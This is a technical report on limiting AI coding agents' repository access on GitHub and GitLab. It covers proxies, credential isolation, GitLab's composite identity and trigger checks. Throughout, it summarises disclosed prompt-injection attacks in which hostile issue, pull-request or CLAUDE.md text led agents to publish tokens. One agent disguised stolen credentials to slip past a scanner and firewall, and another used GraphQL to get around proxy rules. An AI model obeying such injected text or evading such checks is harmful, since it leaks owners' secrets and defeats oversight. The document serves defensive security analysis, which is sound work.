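A token's limits apply to every request made with it, but a session lock can block only the requests that pass through it. An MCP server can refuse calls to its own tools, and a gateway between the agent and its tools can apply one rule across several MCP servers. Neither can stop a request that the agent sends to GitHub another way, such as through a script.

A network proxy can cover those other ways too, if the agent's machine has no other connection to the outside. In an example from OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a restricted environment, the proxy lets Claude Code read from GitHub's API but refuses its attempt to write a file to a repository. The proxy logs the repository, the type of request and the policy behind the refusal. A proxy at Acme could allow requests to addresses containing acme/site and refuse those containing acme/billing.

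Checking addresses is not always enough, however. GitHub's older REST API usually puts the repository's name in the request's address, but its GraphQL API receives every request at one address, with the details inside the message. Haulos ran into this problem while developing Airut, a system for giving Claude Code tasks by email or Slack. Airut's proxy restricted REST requests to listed repositories but let all GraphQL requests through. During one of Haulos's nightly security tests, Claude used GraphQL to open an issue in a public repository that the REST rules blocked.

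Haulos considered blocking GraphQL impractical because GitHub's command-line program depends on it for routine work. The repaired proxy reads each GraphQL message and rejects any that targets a repository outside the permitted set. It can also forbid particular operations, such as opening issues, in every repository. Anthropic, by contrast, blocks GraphQL entirely in cloud sessions. The command-line program's usual commands for issues and pull requests fail there as a result, and Claude has to use built-in tools or REST requests. A few GitHub features that exist only in GraphQL are unavailable. Blocking GraphQL leaves less room for error, since the proxy doesn't have to interpret complicated messages correctly.

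An agent may also be able to get around a proxy through GitHub Actions. If an agent can push a new workflow file, GitHub may run that workflow on a different machine, with the repository's secrets and unrestricted internet access. Haulos dealt with this by confining the Actions jobs as well. Microsoft states that someone with write access must approve workflows triggered by the Copilot cloud agent's pull requests before those workflows run.

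All these locks restrict the agent's path to GitHub but don't reduce the token's own permissions. If the agent finds an organisation-wide token in a file and posts it in a public comment, a stranger can use it to open acme/billing, even if the gateway refused every forbidden call. The locks therefore depend on keeping the token away from the agent.

### GitInject and the credentials left on the runner

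Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) showed in *GitInject*, released in June and since revised, that agents can often reach such credentials. They ran real workflows on GitHub instead of simulating the agent's tools. For each run, their software created a temporary repository, installed a workflow, submitted an attack as an outsider would, inspected the outcome and deleted the repository. They tried eleven attack scenarios on agents from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline) and ran each scenario five times. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack in the configurations tested.

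Several attacks exploited a default setting of `actions/checkout`, GitHub's standard step for copying a repository onto the runner, the machine that runs the job. The step saves the job's GITHUB_TOKEN on disk so that later git commands can use it, and an agent that can read files there can read the token too. In OpenAI's workflow, text in a pull request's description led an agent running GPT-4o mini to publish the token in a comment in all five runs, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 did not publish it in any run.

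Attackers did much better by adding a configuration file to the pull request. Coding agents look for files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which a project's owners leave standing instructions. The tested workflows loaded these files from an outsider's pull request before anyone had accepted it, so the agent received the attacker's text as if it were the owners' instructions. Credential theft succeeded with seven of the nine models, including GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted. The attack also extracted the Gemini API key from Google's workflow. For that test, Isbarov and colleagues had changed the workflow's trigger to give outside pull requests access to secrets, an option Google documents with a security warning.

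With only five runs, a score of zero is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an attack that works up to 43.4% of the time. The successes are more informative, since a single one is enough to lose a credential.

The live runs also found attacks that simulations missed. The researchers compared the live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task with the predictions of three existing simulators. Fourteen combinations worked on GitHub. The best simulator missed ten of those and the other two missed all fourteen, largely because their simulated machines had no leftover credentials to steal. An organisation that tests its agent only in simulation could easily miss that its tokens can be stolen.

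Someone who stole an ordinary GITHUB_TOKEN from a workflow in acme/site could not use it to reach acme/billing, because that token works on only one repository. The risk is greater if Acme gives the checkout step a broader token so that one job can fetch code from several repositories. The step saves that token by default too, and a thief could use it on all of them.

In one scenario, a stranger's issue led Cline's agent, running GPT-4o mini, to publish the names of the owner's private repositories, again in all five runs. Names alone can reveal an unannounced product or a customer. A session lock that covered the command-line program would have blocked the request.

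Isbarov and colleagues then tested several countermeasures against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also ran five ordinary review tasks to see how each countermeasure affected normal reviews.

| Countermeasure | Attacks that still worked, out of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Checkout does not save the token | 6 | 5 |
| Restricted tools for the agent | 5 | 4 |
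| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 3 | 4 |
| The three measures above combined | 2 | 4 |
| Agent runs only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four measures combined | 0 | 3 |

Four of the nine attacks stole credentials. Setting `persist-credentials: false` in the checkout step stopped three of them without affecting the ordinary tasks. The fourth took the Gemini key from a running program, where the setting has no effect. Restricting the agent's tools so that it could not run the commands these attacks needed stopped all four, but one ordinary task also needed those commands. The other five attacks ran up the owner's bill or persuaded the reviewing agent to overlook a planted flaw.

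Removing a saved token prevents the agent from exposing it by publishing the file that stored it. Restricting tools is less certain to work. Isbarov and colleagues caution that they blocked only the commands they tested, and that an agent might reach a credential by other means. Limiting the workflow to trusted authors stopped every attack, but it did so by excluding outsiders, which defeats the purpose of a workflow meant to review their contributions.

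### The "Comment and Control" disclosure

Two months before GitInject appeared, the security engineer Aonan Guan showed similar thefts from three widely used agents. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan's post of 15 April 2026, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026), calls the method "Comment and Control" because GitHub carries both the attacker's text and the stolen credentials, which means the attacker needs no server.

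One target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that inspects pull requests. A malicious pull request title led it to post the workflow's Anthropic API key and GITHUB_TOKEN in a comment. The credentials also appeared in the job's log, where a maintainer was less likely to notice them. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10, blocked a command used in the attack, expanded its security guidance and paid Guan $100. It also said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objected that another command would retrieve the same information. The objection is sound, because blocking individual commands protects only against attacks that the developer has anticipated. Guan recommended giving an agent a short list of permitted tools instead.

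Google's Gemini CLI Action, which answers issues, published its Gemini API key in a public comment. Google paid $1,337 for the report.

The attack on the Copilot cloud agent is more instructive because GitHub had added three protections against credential theft. A filter withheld sensitive values from the commands the agent ran, a scanner checked the agent's changes for credentials before they left the machine, and a firewall restricted its internet connections. Guan hid instructions in an issue so that the person assigning it to Copilot saw only a harmless request. The agent then collected credentials from other programs on the machine, which the filter did not protect. It disguised the credentials so that the scanner did not recognise them, then pushed them to a pull request on GitHub, which the firewall had to allow. The stolen credentials included a GITHUB_TOKEN, a token for Copilot's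 own service and a value stored as a personal access token.

GitHub first closed the report, saying that the problem was known and that it could not reproduce the attack. After Guan supplied evidence from the agent's code that such access was meant to be blocked, GitHub reopened the report and paid $500. It called the exposure an architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions.

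The agent may have stayed within its one repository throughout the attack. The damage depended on what else the stolen tokens gave access to, which Guan does not specify. GitHub revokes the Copilot agent's GitHub token at the end of the session, so a thief would have to use it before then. The other credentials may have lasted longer.

Attackers can also steal a token without manipulating the model. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Codex flaw let attackers steal GitHub access tokens through command injection* describes a finding by the security company BeyondTrust. A malicious branch name could run commands that exposed a GitHub token while Codex was setting up the agent's container, so the model's behavior could not have prevented the theft.

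### Keeping credentials outside the agent's container

These thefts were possible because the credentials were on the same machine as the agent. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, Agentic Workflows was designed from the start to separate them. In an ordinary Actions job, programs on the runner can read one another's settings and files. Agentic Workflows runs the agent in a container, an isolated environment on the machine, and keeps the credentials in separate containers.

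To read an issue, the agent sends a request without a credential to a gateway in a separate container. The gateway starts the GitHub MCP server, which fetches the issue using a token that the agent never receives. Another container holds the key for the language model and adds it to the agent's requests to the model's provider. A firewall controls the remaining internet traffic. The agent can only propose changes to GitHub; other programs check them and carry them out after the agent has finished.

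An empty container would be safest, but a coding agent needs compilers and other programs already installed on the runner. GitHub therefore lets the agent read the runner's files but not change them, and covers selected folders with empty ones. Rebuilding the tools inside the container would have duplicated work and required more openings in the firewall. With this approach, GitHub must cover every folder that might hold a secret. If something gets through, logs at each boundary help investigators reconstruct what happened, but any harm from a public comment has already occurred by then.

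Claude Code's cloud sessions also keep GitHub credentials on Anthropic's servers, and the proxy adds them to a request after it has left the virtual machine. Users can bypass this protection by putting their own GitHub token in the environment's settings, because Anthropic passes that token into the machine unchanged. An organisation that runs the sessions on its own computers has to arrange its own credentials, and may or may not keep them away from the agent.

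If Copilot's credentials had been in separate containers, Guan's attack could not have collected them from neighbouring programs. GitHub Agentic Workflows has this separation, but GitLost still succeeded against it because the agent didn't need to steal the organisation-wide token. The agent asked for a private file, and GitHub's tools used the token to fetch it. Isolation prevents an attacker from taking the token, while a lock such as `allowed-repos: current` prevents the agent from using it on acme/billing. If Acme relies on a broad token, it needs both. With both in place and no other source of private data in the session, even an attacker who chose every call could not get the billing code out.

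### What a lock costs

Some of Acme's work spans more than one repository. To update a price on the website, a developer would run one session on acme/billing to find the price, copy it, and start another on acme/site to change the page. The developer might paste too much, but a stranger's issue can no longer control what gets copied. Copying from acme/site to acme/billing is safer. A hostile issue could mislead the session on acme/billing into damaging the code there, but that session would have no public repository in which to publish the code.

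Coordinating sessions takes more work as the number of repositories grows. After a change to a shared library, someone has to start a session for each repository that uses it and fit the results together, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

A list of several repositories can recover most of this if the same people can read all of them. If the library and the projects that use it are private and open to the same employees, a session confined to that group can move code among them without showing it to anyone new, provided it has no other outlet. Adding acme/site to the list, making one of the projects public, or inviting an outside agency into one would remove that protection, so somebody has to review the list whenever access changes.

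Tools that connect sessions can also weaken a lock. Anthropic offers projects, in which one conversation coordinates parallel cloud sessions across a user's repositories and receives their reports. Suppose the coordinating conversation learned a customer's details from a session on acme/billing and included them in its instructions for a session on the public repository acme/site. The details could then reach the public repository even though each session obeyed its own lock. Acme would have to treat the coordinating conversation and all its sessions as a single session when deciding which repositories to allow.

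Moving a session can have a similar effect. A user can transfer a Claude Code cloud session to a terminal on their own computer, and the conversation moves with it. That conversation may include hostile text the agent read in acme/site. The cloud proxy no longer applies on the user's computer, which holds their own credentials and perhaps a copy of acme/billing. Starting a new local session would leave the hostile text behind, but the user would have to explain the task again.

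## GitLab's combined identity for agent and user

Token and session limits determine which repositories an agent can open. A platform also has to decide whose permissions the agent uses, because people with different access may start the same agent.

An agent can act as the user who started it, with all of that user's access. It can instead act through its own account, which has the same access whoever starts the agent. An employee could then ask the agent for a file that the employee isn't allowed to open, a problem known as privilege escalation. A third option is for the platform to allow the agent to do only what both the user and the agent's own account are allowed to do. GitHub applies this limit when a user signs in through a GitHub App. GitLab applies it to many of its agents and calls it composite identity.

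### How GitLab authorises a request

GitLab calls its AI features GitLab Duo. A flow is a task that Duo agents carry out on a runner, usually with nobody watching. A GitLab project holds a repository with its issues and merge requests, and a group holds projects. If Acme used GitLab, acme/site would be a public project and acme/billing a private one, both in a top-level group called acme.

When Acme enables a flow, GitLab creates a service account (an account that belongs to a program) for it. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, the service account joins each project where Acme enables the flow. It has the Developer role, which lets it push code. When a person starts the flow, GitLab issues a token that belongs to the service account but also carries that person's user ID.

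GitLab then checks every request against both the service account's permissions and the person's, without involving the model. *Composite Identity*, GitLab's guide for its own developers, explains that both checks must succeed. When GitLab (2025) announced the system, it stated that a token with no person attached gives no access.

GitLab made that announcement on 29 January 2025, for an integration with Amazon's coding agent, Amazon Q. According to GitLab's records from the time, it extended composite identity to its own Duo flows in version 18.3, released in August 2025, but only behind a feature flag. *Agent Identity for the Duo Agent Platform*, a GitLab planning document, dates the feature to version 18.4, a month later. Composite identity now covers flows supplied by GitLab, flows written by customers, and outside agents that run on GitLab's runners. It doesn't cover Duo's chat assistant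 or scheduled flows.

### The rule applied to Acme

Let U be the set of private projects the user can open, and S the set the service account belongs to. The flow can open the projects in both sets (U ∩ S). Suppose Acme has enabled the same flow in acme/site and acme/billing, so the flow's service account belongs to both. The sets below include acme/site, even though it is public, because the flow also works there.

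A contractor who has access to acme/site but not to acme/billing starts the flow:

- U = {acme/site}
- S = {acme/site, acme/billing}
- U ∩ S = {acme/site}

The flow cannot open acme/billing, no matter what instructions the contractor gives it or a stranger writes in an issue. If the flow had used only the service account's permissions, the contractor could have read the billing code through it.

Next, a maintainer of both projects starts the same flow:

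- U = {acme/site, acme/billing}
- S = {acme/site, acme/billing}
- U ∩ S = {acme/site, acme/billing}

GitLab reduces the maintainer's role to Developer for the run, but a Developer can still read code and post comments. If the flow reads a stranger's issue in acme/site and follows the instructions in it, it can fetch the billing code and post it under the issue, because both permission checks succeed at every step. Composite identity prevents users from gaining access through an agent, but a stranger can still exploit access the user already has.

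A vulnerability report on GitLab's issue tracker describes a small leak of this kind. An outsider hid text in a merge request, and a user with more access asked Duo to review it. The review revealed a reference to a confidential issue, which the outsider could then read.

Acme can close this route by making S smaller. If the service account belongs only to acme/site, U ∩ S contains only acme/site, even when the maintainer starts the flow. But enabling a flow in acme/billing also widens what it can read when somebody runs it in acme/site. GitLab confirms that a flow can reach a project where it is enabled even if the user has never run it there. Acme could write a separate custom flow for each project, since each flow has its own service account, or move acme/billing to another top-level group.

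The rule also depends on GitLab linking each run to the right user. According to vuln.today, a flaw in several versions up to 19.0 let a user with few permissions run certain Duo workflows under someone else's identity. If a contractor could run a flow as the maintainer, the agent would be limited by the maintainer's permissions instead of the contractor's.

### Chat, schedules and the sandbox

GitLab's products use all three kinds of authority.

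| How the agent runs | Whose authority it uses | Private projects it can open | Does a person approve its writes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow that a person starts | What the person and the service account share | Those open to both, within one top-level group | No |
| Flow on a schedule | A service account made for that schedule | Those the account belongs to, at first only one | No |
| Duo chat in the browser | The user's | All that the user can open | Yes |
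| Duo chat in a code editor | The user's | All that the user can open, plus local files in the working directory | Yes |

GitLab's scheduled flow, which is in beta, has no second identity to limit its access. It may still be safer for Acme than a flow the maintainer starts, because GitLab adds the scheduled flow's service account only to the project that owns the schedule. A weekly summary of old issues in acme/site could read a lot of text from strangers but couldn't open acme/billing. That protection ends if someone adds the account to another private project.

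Chat is the least secure arrangement because the agent has the user's full access while reading whatever public text the user asks about. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* acknowledges that chat can meet all the conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta" and that security then depends mainly on human approval.

GitLab is more confident about flows, saying that their sandbox, restricted scope and limited tools break the trifecta. The sandbox blocks connections to outside servers, and the flow can write only within its top-level group. But acme/site is public and in the same group as acme/billing, so the flow can still publish billing code in a comment there. GitLab's guide gives an example of a flow posting a stolen token in a public merge request. GitLab's conclusion would hold for a group with no public projects and no outside members, provided the flow's tools cannot publish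 elsewhere.

The guide also recommends splitting a code reviewer into two agents. One reads the merge request and writes an analysis, and the other posts the analysis without seeing the merge request. This makes it harder for hostile instructions to reach the agent that can write. But if the reading agent can open acme/billing, an attacker could make it put billing code in the analysis, and the second agent might post it. To prevent this, Acme would also have to keep private data away from the reading agent.

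### Tokens within a flow

A flow uses two kinds of token. The one that carries the composite identity has two scopes, `ai_workflows` and `mcp`, which restrict the kinds of request it can make. The two permission checks determine which projects it can access.

The other is a CI job token, which GitLab creates for each job in its automation system, CI/CD, and revokes when the job ends. GitLab's *CI/CD job token* explains that the token has the access level of the user who started the job, but can open another private project only if that project's allowlist includes the project running the job. By default, a project's allowlist contains only that project, so a job in acme/site cannot use its token to open acme/billing, even if the maintainer started the job.

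Acme would lose that protection by adding acme/site to the allowlist of acme/billing. Adding the acme group would have the same effect and also admit any project Acme later creates in the group. On installations that customers run themselves, a project's maintainers can turn the allowlist off unless an administrator enforces it.

The allowlist applies only to job tokens. In the maintainer's case, the flow could still request billing code with its composite token, so Acme has to restrict the service account's membership too. After a leak, Acme's investigators would have incomplete audit events, because GitLab can log a flow's REST requests there but not its GraphQL requests or git downloads. They would also need to examine the job logs, which may show a repository checkout.

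### Who can trigger a flow

According to GitLab's *Triggers*, a user needs the Maintainer or Owner role to create a trigger in a project. A trigger can start a flow when someone mentions its service account (since version 18.3), assigns that account to an issue (since 18.5), or creates an issue (since 19.1, released in June 2026).

A human user must perform the action that triggers a flow. Bots and other flows cannot do so, except that when one flow finishes, GitLab can change an issue's status and so start another. Creating an issue by email through GitLab's Service Desk does not trigger a flow.

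GitLab's rules for these events do not specify a minimum role for the person who triggers them, so it is unclear whether a stranger who opens an issue in acme/site could start a flow. If so, composite identity would keep the flow out of acme/billing, because the stranger has no access to it. The risk is greater when the maintainer assigns the stranger's issue to the agent, because the flow then runs with the maintainer's access.

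GitLab's *DAP reviewer assignment* shows how a routine design change can alter that access. A flow that suggests reviewers for a merge request currently uses the permissions of the request's author. The proposed version would use the permissions of whoever marks the request as ready, often a maintainer. GitLab employees discuss whether this would help the flow work for authors with few permissions. For a merge request from an outsider, it could also give the flow access to projects that the author cannot open.

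Requiring a human user doesn't ensure that a person decided to start a Duo session. An assistant connected to GitLab's MCP server acts through a person's account and can start one with a tool GitLab provides. The server instructs the assistant to ask the user first, but this protection works only if the model follows that instruction.

### Controls on GitLab's MCP server

GitLab's MCP server gives an outside assistant, such as Claude Desktop, access to what its user can open. The user signs in through OAuth, and the token must have the `mcp` scope. GitLab rejects project access tokens, which belong to a single project, so Acme cannot use one to confine an assistant to acme/site. GitLab makes users responsible for guarding against prompt injection and advises them to use the tools only with content they trust, which would rule out issues written by strangers.

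A user can ask the server to list only certain groups of tools, such as those for issues. The setting treats acme/site and acme/billing the same, so it can't limit an agent to one of them. Hiding a tool also doesn't always disable it, because GitLab still lets programs call some superseded tools by name.

For stronger control, administrators can set rules that allow a tool, deny it or require the user's approval. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes these rules, which are in beta and also apply to Duo chat and flows. A project can have stricter rules than its group. If Acme has turned on enforcement of denials, GitLab checks each tool call an assistant makes through the MCP server against the rules for the project or group named in the call.

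Denying writes in acme/site would not be enough, because an attacker could direct the assistant to write to a public project outside Acme's control. Denying every tool that can read acme/billing would be more effective, provided that no search tool can return its contents when the request doesn't name the project. Developers would then lose those tools for legitimate work on the billing code. Acme should also set each rule explicitly, because GitLab's documentation is inconsistent about the default for writes. They require user approval according to a table, but according to the text, a tool without a rule runs without approval.

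### Before and after the 2025 disclosure

Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes how hidden text in a public project led Duo's chat assistant to leak private source code. Legit Security reported the flaw on 12 February 2025 and published it on 22 May. GitLab's patch stopped Duo from displaying images and forms that point to domains outside gitlab.com. This blocked the method of leaking code used in the demonstration, regardless of what the model did, but did not stop an agent from putting private text in a comment.

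Two of GitLab's main controls predate Legit Security's report of the flaw. GitLab introduced the job token allowlist in version 15.9, released in February 2023, and announced composite identity two weeks before the report. Composite identity would not have prevented the leak, because chat acts as the user and the victim could open the private project.

The extension of composite identity to Duo flows and the event triggers came later. GitLab also later added tool groups and tool rules for its MCP server, which are not mentioned in its documentation for an earlier beta. GitLab presents all of these as general features and doesn't connect them to the disclosure. It does credit a different report, from Persistent Security, for protections against prompt injection that it added before the Duo Agent Platform's public beta in July 2025, but GitLab's *Securing AI together* (2025) doesn't specify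 them.

GitLab now also offers a scanner for prompt injection. On GitLab.com, its default setting records suspicious text without blocking it. Another setting blocks the attacks it detects, but this only reduces the risk of a leak.

### GitHub's principle

In November 2025, GitHub published security principles for its agents. Under one of them, an agent works with the permissions of the user who started it. GitHub also attributes the agent's actions to both the user and the agent. For Acme, this principle gives the same results as in the two worked cases, where the maintainer's agent can open acme/billing and the contractor's cannot. GitLab's rule can be stricter, because Acme can give the service account less access than the maintainer has.

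GitHub confines the Copilot cloud agent to one repository, so a maintainer who assigns it an issue in acme/site doesn't give it access to acme/billing. But a GitLab flow working in acme/site can also access acme/billing if Acme has enabled the flow in both projects.

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, by contrast, an extra credential like the one in GitLost gives the agent the same access no matter who starts the run. Under GitLab's rule, the agent could not have opened the private repositories if an outsider had started the flow, but it might have if an employee had started it by assigning the outsider's issue.

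## Who may start the agent

GitLab's composite identity makes an agent's access depend on who started it, while a trigger check decides whether the agent runs at all. Before the run, an ordinary program looks up the account that triggered the agent and blocks the run if that account lacks a required permission, usually write access to the repository. The model isn't involved in the check, so a stranger can't pass it with a cleverly worded issue.

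The check establishes only who started the run, and someone else often wrote the text the agent reads. Suppose a stranger opens an issue in acme/site and a maintainer assigns it to the agent. The run passes the check because the maintainer has write access, and the agent then reads the stranger's issue. The workflow in GitLost started with an assignment like this one.

Automation also separates what starts the agent from who writes the text it reads. Acme might schedule an agent to summarise the new issues in acme/site every Monday, and strangers would have written much of what it reads.

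*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct triggering, where an outsider's action starts the agent, from indirect triggering, where an authorised user starts the agent and it then processes the outsider's text. A check on who is starting the agent can prevent only direct triggering.

### The default rules

On pull requests, the Copilot cloud agent responds only to people with write access, and since August 2025 only when they mention it in a comment. The change lets people leave notes that Copilot won't treat as commands. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* attributes the change to user feedback, not to a security disclosure.

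Anthropic and OpenAI each publish an action, a packaged step for GitHub Actions workflows, that runs their coding agent. By default, only users with write access can run OpenAI's action, according to its README, *Codex GitHub Action*. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) quotes the same rule from Anthropic's security documentation. OpenAI's README already described its check in October 2025, and Anthropic's was in place when the first of the disclosures described below appeared later that year, so neither vendor introduced its check in response to them.

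In GitHub Agentic Workflows, only people with the write, maintainer or admin role can start a run by default, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. Pull requests from outside copies of the repository don't start one unless the workflow's author allows it. The role check applies to runs that begin with an issue, a pull request or a push, but not to scheduled runs or runs that follow another workflow, because GitHub classes those triggers as safe. Strangers can't directly start these runs, but a scheduled run such as Acme's Monday summary would still contain a lot of text written by strangers.

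| Agent | Who can start it by default | Settings that admit others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code action | People with write access | `allowed_non_write_users` for people, `allowed_bots` for programs |
| Codex action | People with write access | `allow-users` for people, `allow-bots` and `allow-bot-users` for programs |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | People with the write, maintainer or admin role | `roles` for people, `bots` for programs |
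| Google's Gemini action | Anyone who can cause the workflow's trigger event | None needed |

Google's action for its Gemini agent, `run-gemini-cli`, is the exception. In *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, the cloud security company Wiz lists it among the actions with no permission check of their own, which leaves the check to whoever writes the workflow. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, also found no such control in the action. They add that Google's example workflow for sorting issues let outsiders reach the agent until the researchers reported it, and that the latest version fixes the problem. Their account doesn't make clear whether Google added a check to the action or only corrected the example, so Acme should write its own condition limiting who can start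 the agent.

For workflows that start on a comment, Wiz suggests a condition that admits only the repository's owners, members and collaborators. This is looser than requiring write access, because a collaborator may hold only GitHub's triage role, which allows managing labels but not changing code.

### Why projects lift the check

A project that wants an agent to help sort bug reports has to let it run on issues opened by strangers, because requiring write access would limit it to issues the maintainers opened. Such projects set `allowed_non_write_users` or `allow-users` to `*`, which admits everyone, or set `roles` to `all`.

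Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting issues used the asterisk, with a comment that this was required if people without write access opened issues. According to RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, many repositories inherited the setting from that example. Wang and colleagues found that a workflow for labeling new issues in OpenAI's own Codex repository also admitted all users. OpenAI acknowledged their report.

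GitHub also recommends running an agent on every new issue and pull request. Its guide to automated maintenance, *Example*, proposes a workflow called Repo Assist that does this so that the project ignores nobody. For safety, the workflow relies on filtering what the agent reads and limiting what it can write. GitHub also provides a setting that skips runs for owners, members and collaborators, so that only outsiders can start the agent.

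*PromptPwnd* (Daelman), published by the security company Aikido in late 2025, describes how a stranger could attack one such workflow, in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The workflow copied each new issue's title and body into the agent's instructions. The agent had keys for Gemini and Google Cloud, along with a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. In a private copy of the repository with test credentials, a malicious issue led the agent to publish the Gemini key and the GitHub token in the text of the issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

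Aikido says at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the same pattern, but it does not name them, and it sells a scanner that looks for the pattern. Daelman notes that only some of the affected workflows had a confirmed route to an exploit. The demonstration itself is solid, but it exposed credentials, not a private repository. How much further an attacker could have gone depends on what those credentials gave access to.

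Daelman also tested the Claude Code action with its trigger check lifted for everyone. An attacker who could start such a workflow could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token, even if the workflow did not copy the attacker's text into the instructions and Claude fetched it with its own tools. The Codex action was harder to exploit because a workflow's author had to lift the trigger check and also weaken a separate setting that, by default, removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner.

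Anthropic's documentation called `allowed_non_write_users` a significant security risk and advised using it only with very limited permissions, such as permission to label issues. RyotaK objects that GitHub has no separate permission for labels, so a token that can label issues can also edit or delete them. The workflow also needs an Anthropic API key, which is valuable to an attacker. Until RyotaK reported the problem in January 2026, the action posted a public summary of each run, which an attacker could use to extract data even if the agent could not comment.

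On 17 February 2026 attackers targeted real users by exploiting a similar misconfiguration in the workflows of Cline, a coding agent. Wang and colleagues, citing an analysis by the security company Snyk, describe how the attackers used an injection through an issue to reach the project's release process and publish a package without authorisation.

### Apps, bots and borrowed names

A project can leave the check in place and still let strangers start the agent, because programs also open issues and pull requests. On GitHub, such a program usually acts as a GitHub App, with an account name that ends in "[bot]". Wiz found that the Claude Code and Codex actions recognised apps by that ending alone, without verifying whether the app was installed on the repository or had write access to it.

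Anyone can create a GitHub App, and an app can open an issue in a public repository where it isn't installed. A stranger could therefore use one to start the agent. In the Codex action, this worked only if the workflow's author had turned on `allow-bots`, which is off by default.

The Claude Code action was more exposed. It has one mode that answers people who mention Claude and another, called agent mode, that carries out instructions written into the workflow. The first mode checked that a human had triggered it, but RyotaK found that agent mode did not, so a stranger's app could start it even if no one had relaxed any settings. RyotaK reported this on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing apps unless the workflow's author allows them.

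By default, the action's token could change code in the repository where the action ran. Anthropic ran the same kind of workflow in the repository that holds the action, so an attacker could have altered the action and had the altered version run in every project that used it. If acme/billing had been one of those projects, its code would have been at risk even though strangers can't open issues there.

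Listing the permitted bots by name is safer, but Wiz found two ways around that too. If a listed name is not taken, an attacker can register an app under it. The attacker can also start a run through a real bot on the list. Many projects allow Dependabot, GitHub's program for proposing dependency updates. An attacker can get Dependabot to act on the attacker's own pull request, and GitHub then records Dependabot as the account behind the run. In Wiz's test, the Claude Code action blocked a run under the attacker's name but accepted the next one under Dependabot's.

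OpenAI responded to Wiz by removing Dependabot from the accounts it trusts and adding `allow-bot-users`, which admits specific bots. The older `allow-bots` setting now covers only GitHub's own Actions bot, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI in GitHub Actions* (2026). Anthropic clarified in its documentation that a bot on the allowed list can start the agent without write access. The warning is accurate, but the weakness remains for anyone who lists a bot.

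*Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Novee found vulnerabilities in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI through which a single untrusted issue could compromise an automated workflow. Novee researcher Elad Meged took secrets from the vendors' own repositories using the agents' default configurations, according to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026). Strangers may therefore be able to reach an agent that runs on its default settings.

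### How many workflows have a check

Wang and colleagues provide the best figures on how projects use these checks. They gathered AI-related actions from GitHub's marketplace and from searches, and found 1,033 with usable descriptions. They used a language model to record from each description whether the action accepts instructions, whether later steps can use its output, and whether it controls who may call it. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries.

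Only 21 of the 1,033 actions (2%) had an explicit control on who may call them. That figure overstates the problem, because nearly 30% of the actions did not use a language model and only 160 ran an agent. Of the ten most widely used actions, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's had such a control, but those two accounted for roughly three-quarters of the uses.

The researchers then examined 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. Their program, TaintAWI, traces text that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title, through the workflow file to the agent's instructions, and traces the agent's output into later commands that use it. It then looks for a check that would block the outsider, and does not count an instruction telling the model to ignore prompt injections.

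TaintAWI found a risky path in 881 workflows. An effective check blocked that path in 362 of them. The action's own check did so in 335, while a condition written by the workflow's author did so in only 56 (29 had both). TaintAWI reported the other 519 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 496 by manual review, including 343 that nobody had reported before. In most of the confirmed workflows (429), the path began with the title or body of an issue.

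Dividing the confirmed cases by the number of workflows that use each action shows a large difference:

| Action | Has its own check | Workflows using it | Confirmed exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Gemini action | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub's `ai-inference` | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The safe defaults probably explain much of this, since so few authors write their own checks, but projects also use the actions for different jobs. GitHub's `ai-inference` sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. Many projects use it to summarise new issues, a job that requires reading strangers' text.

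A confirmed case may also be fairly harmless, such as one where a stranger could make a workflow apply the wrong label. Wang and colleagues did not count how many of the workflows could read a private repository, so their figures measure how often strangers can influence an agent, not how often they could cause a cross-repository leak.

In another respect, the study probably undercounts, because TaintAWI follows text that a workflow copies into the agent's instructions and can miss text that the agent fetches itself. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it retrieve the text with a restricted command. Daelman's tests suggest that this offers little protection, because Claude leaked tokens after fetching the text itself.

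In a broader study of 112,568 GitHub workflows of all kinds, Fendley and colleagues identified 4,174 that an outsider could hijack, for example to steal credentials. Their analysis covers text that an agent fetches, and their definition includes runs that a trusted user starts, so the total doesn't show how many hijackings a trigger check would have prevented.

### When a trusted person starts the run

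*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM Research's 2025 test of an unnamed proprietary assistant that finds and fixes bugs reported in GitHub issues. A trusted developer starts the assistant by applying a special tag to an issue. The assistant then copies the repository to its own servers, reads the issue and all the comments, and posts a suggested fix.

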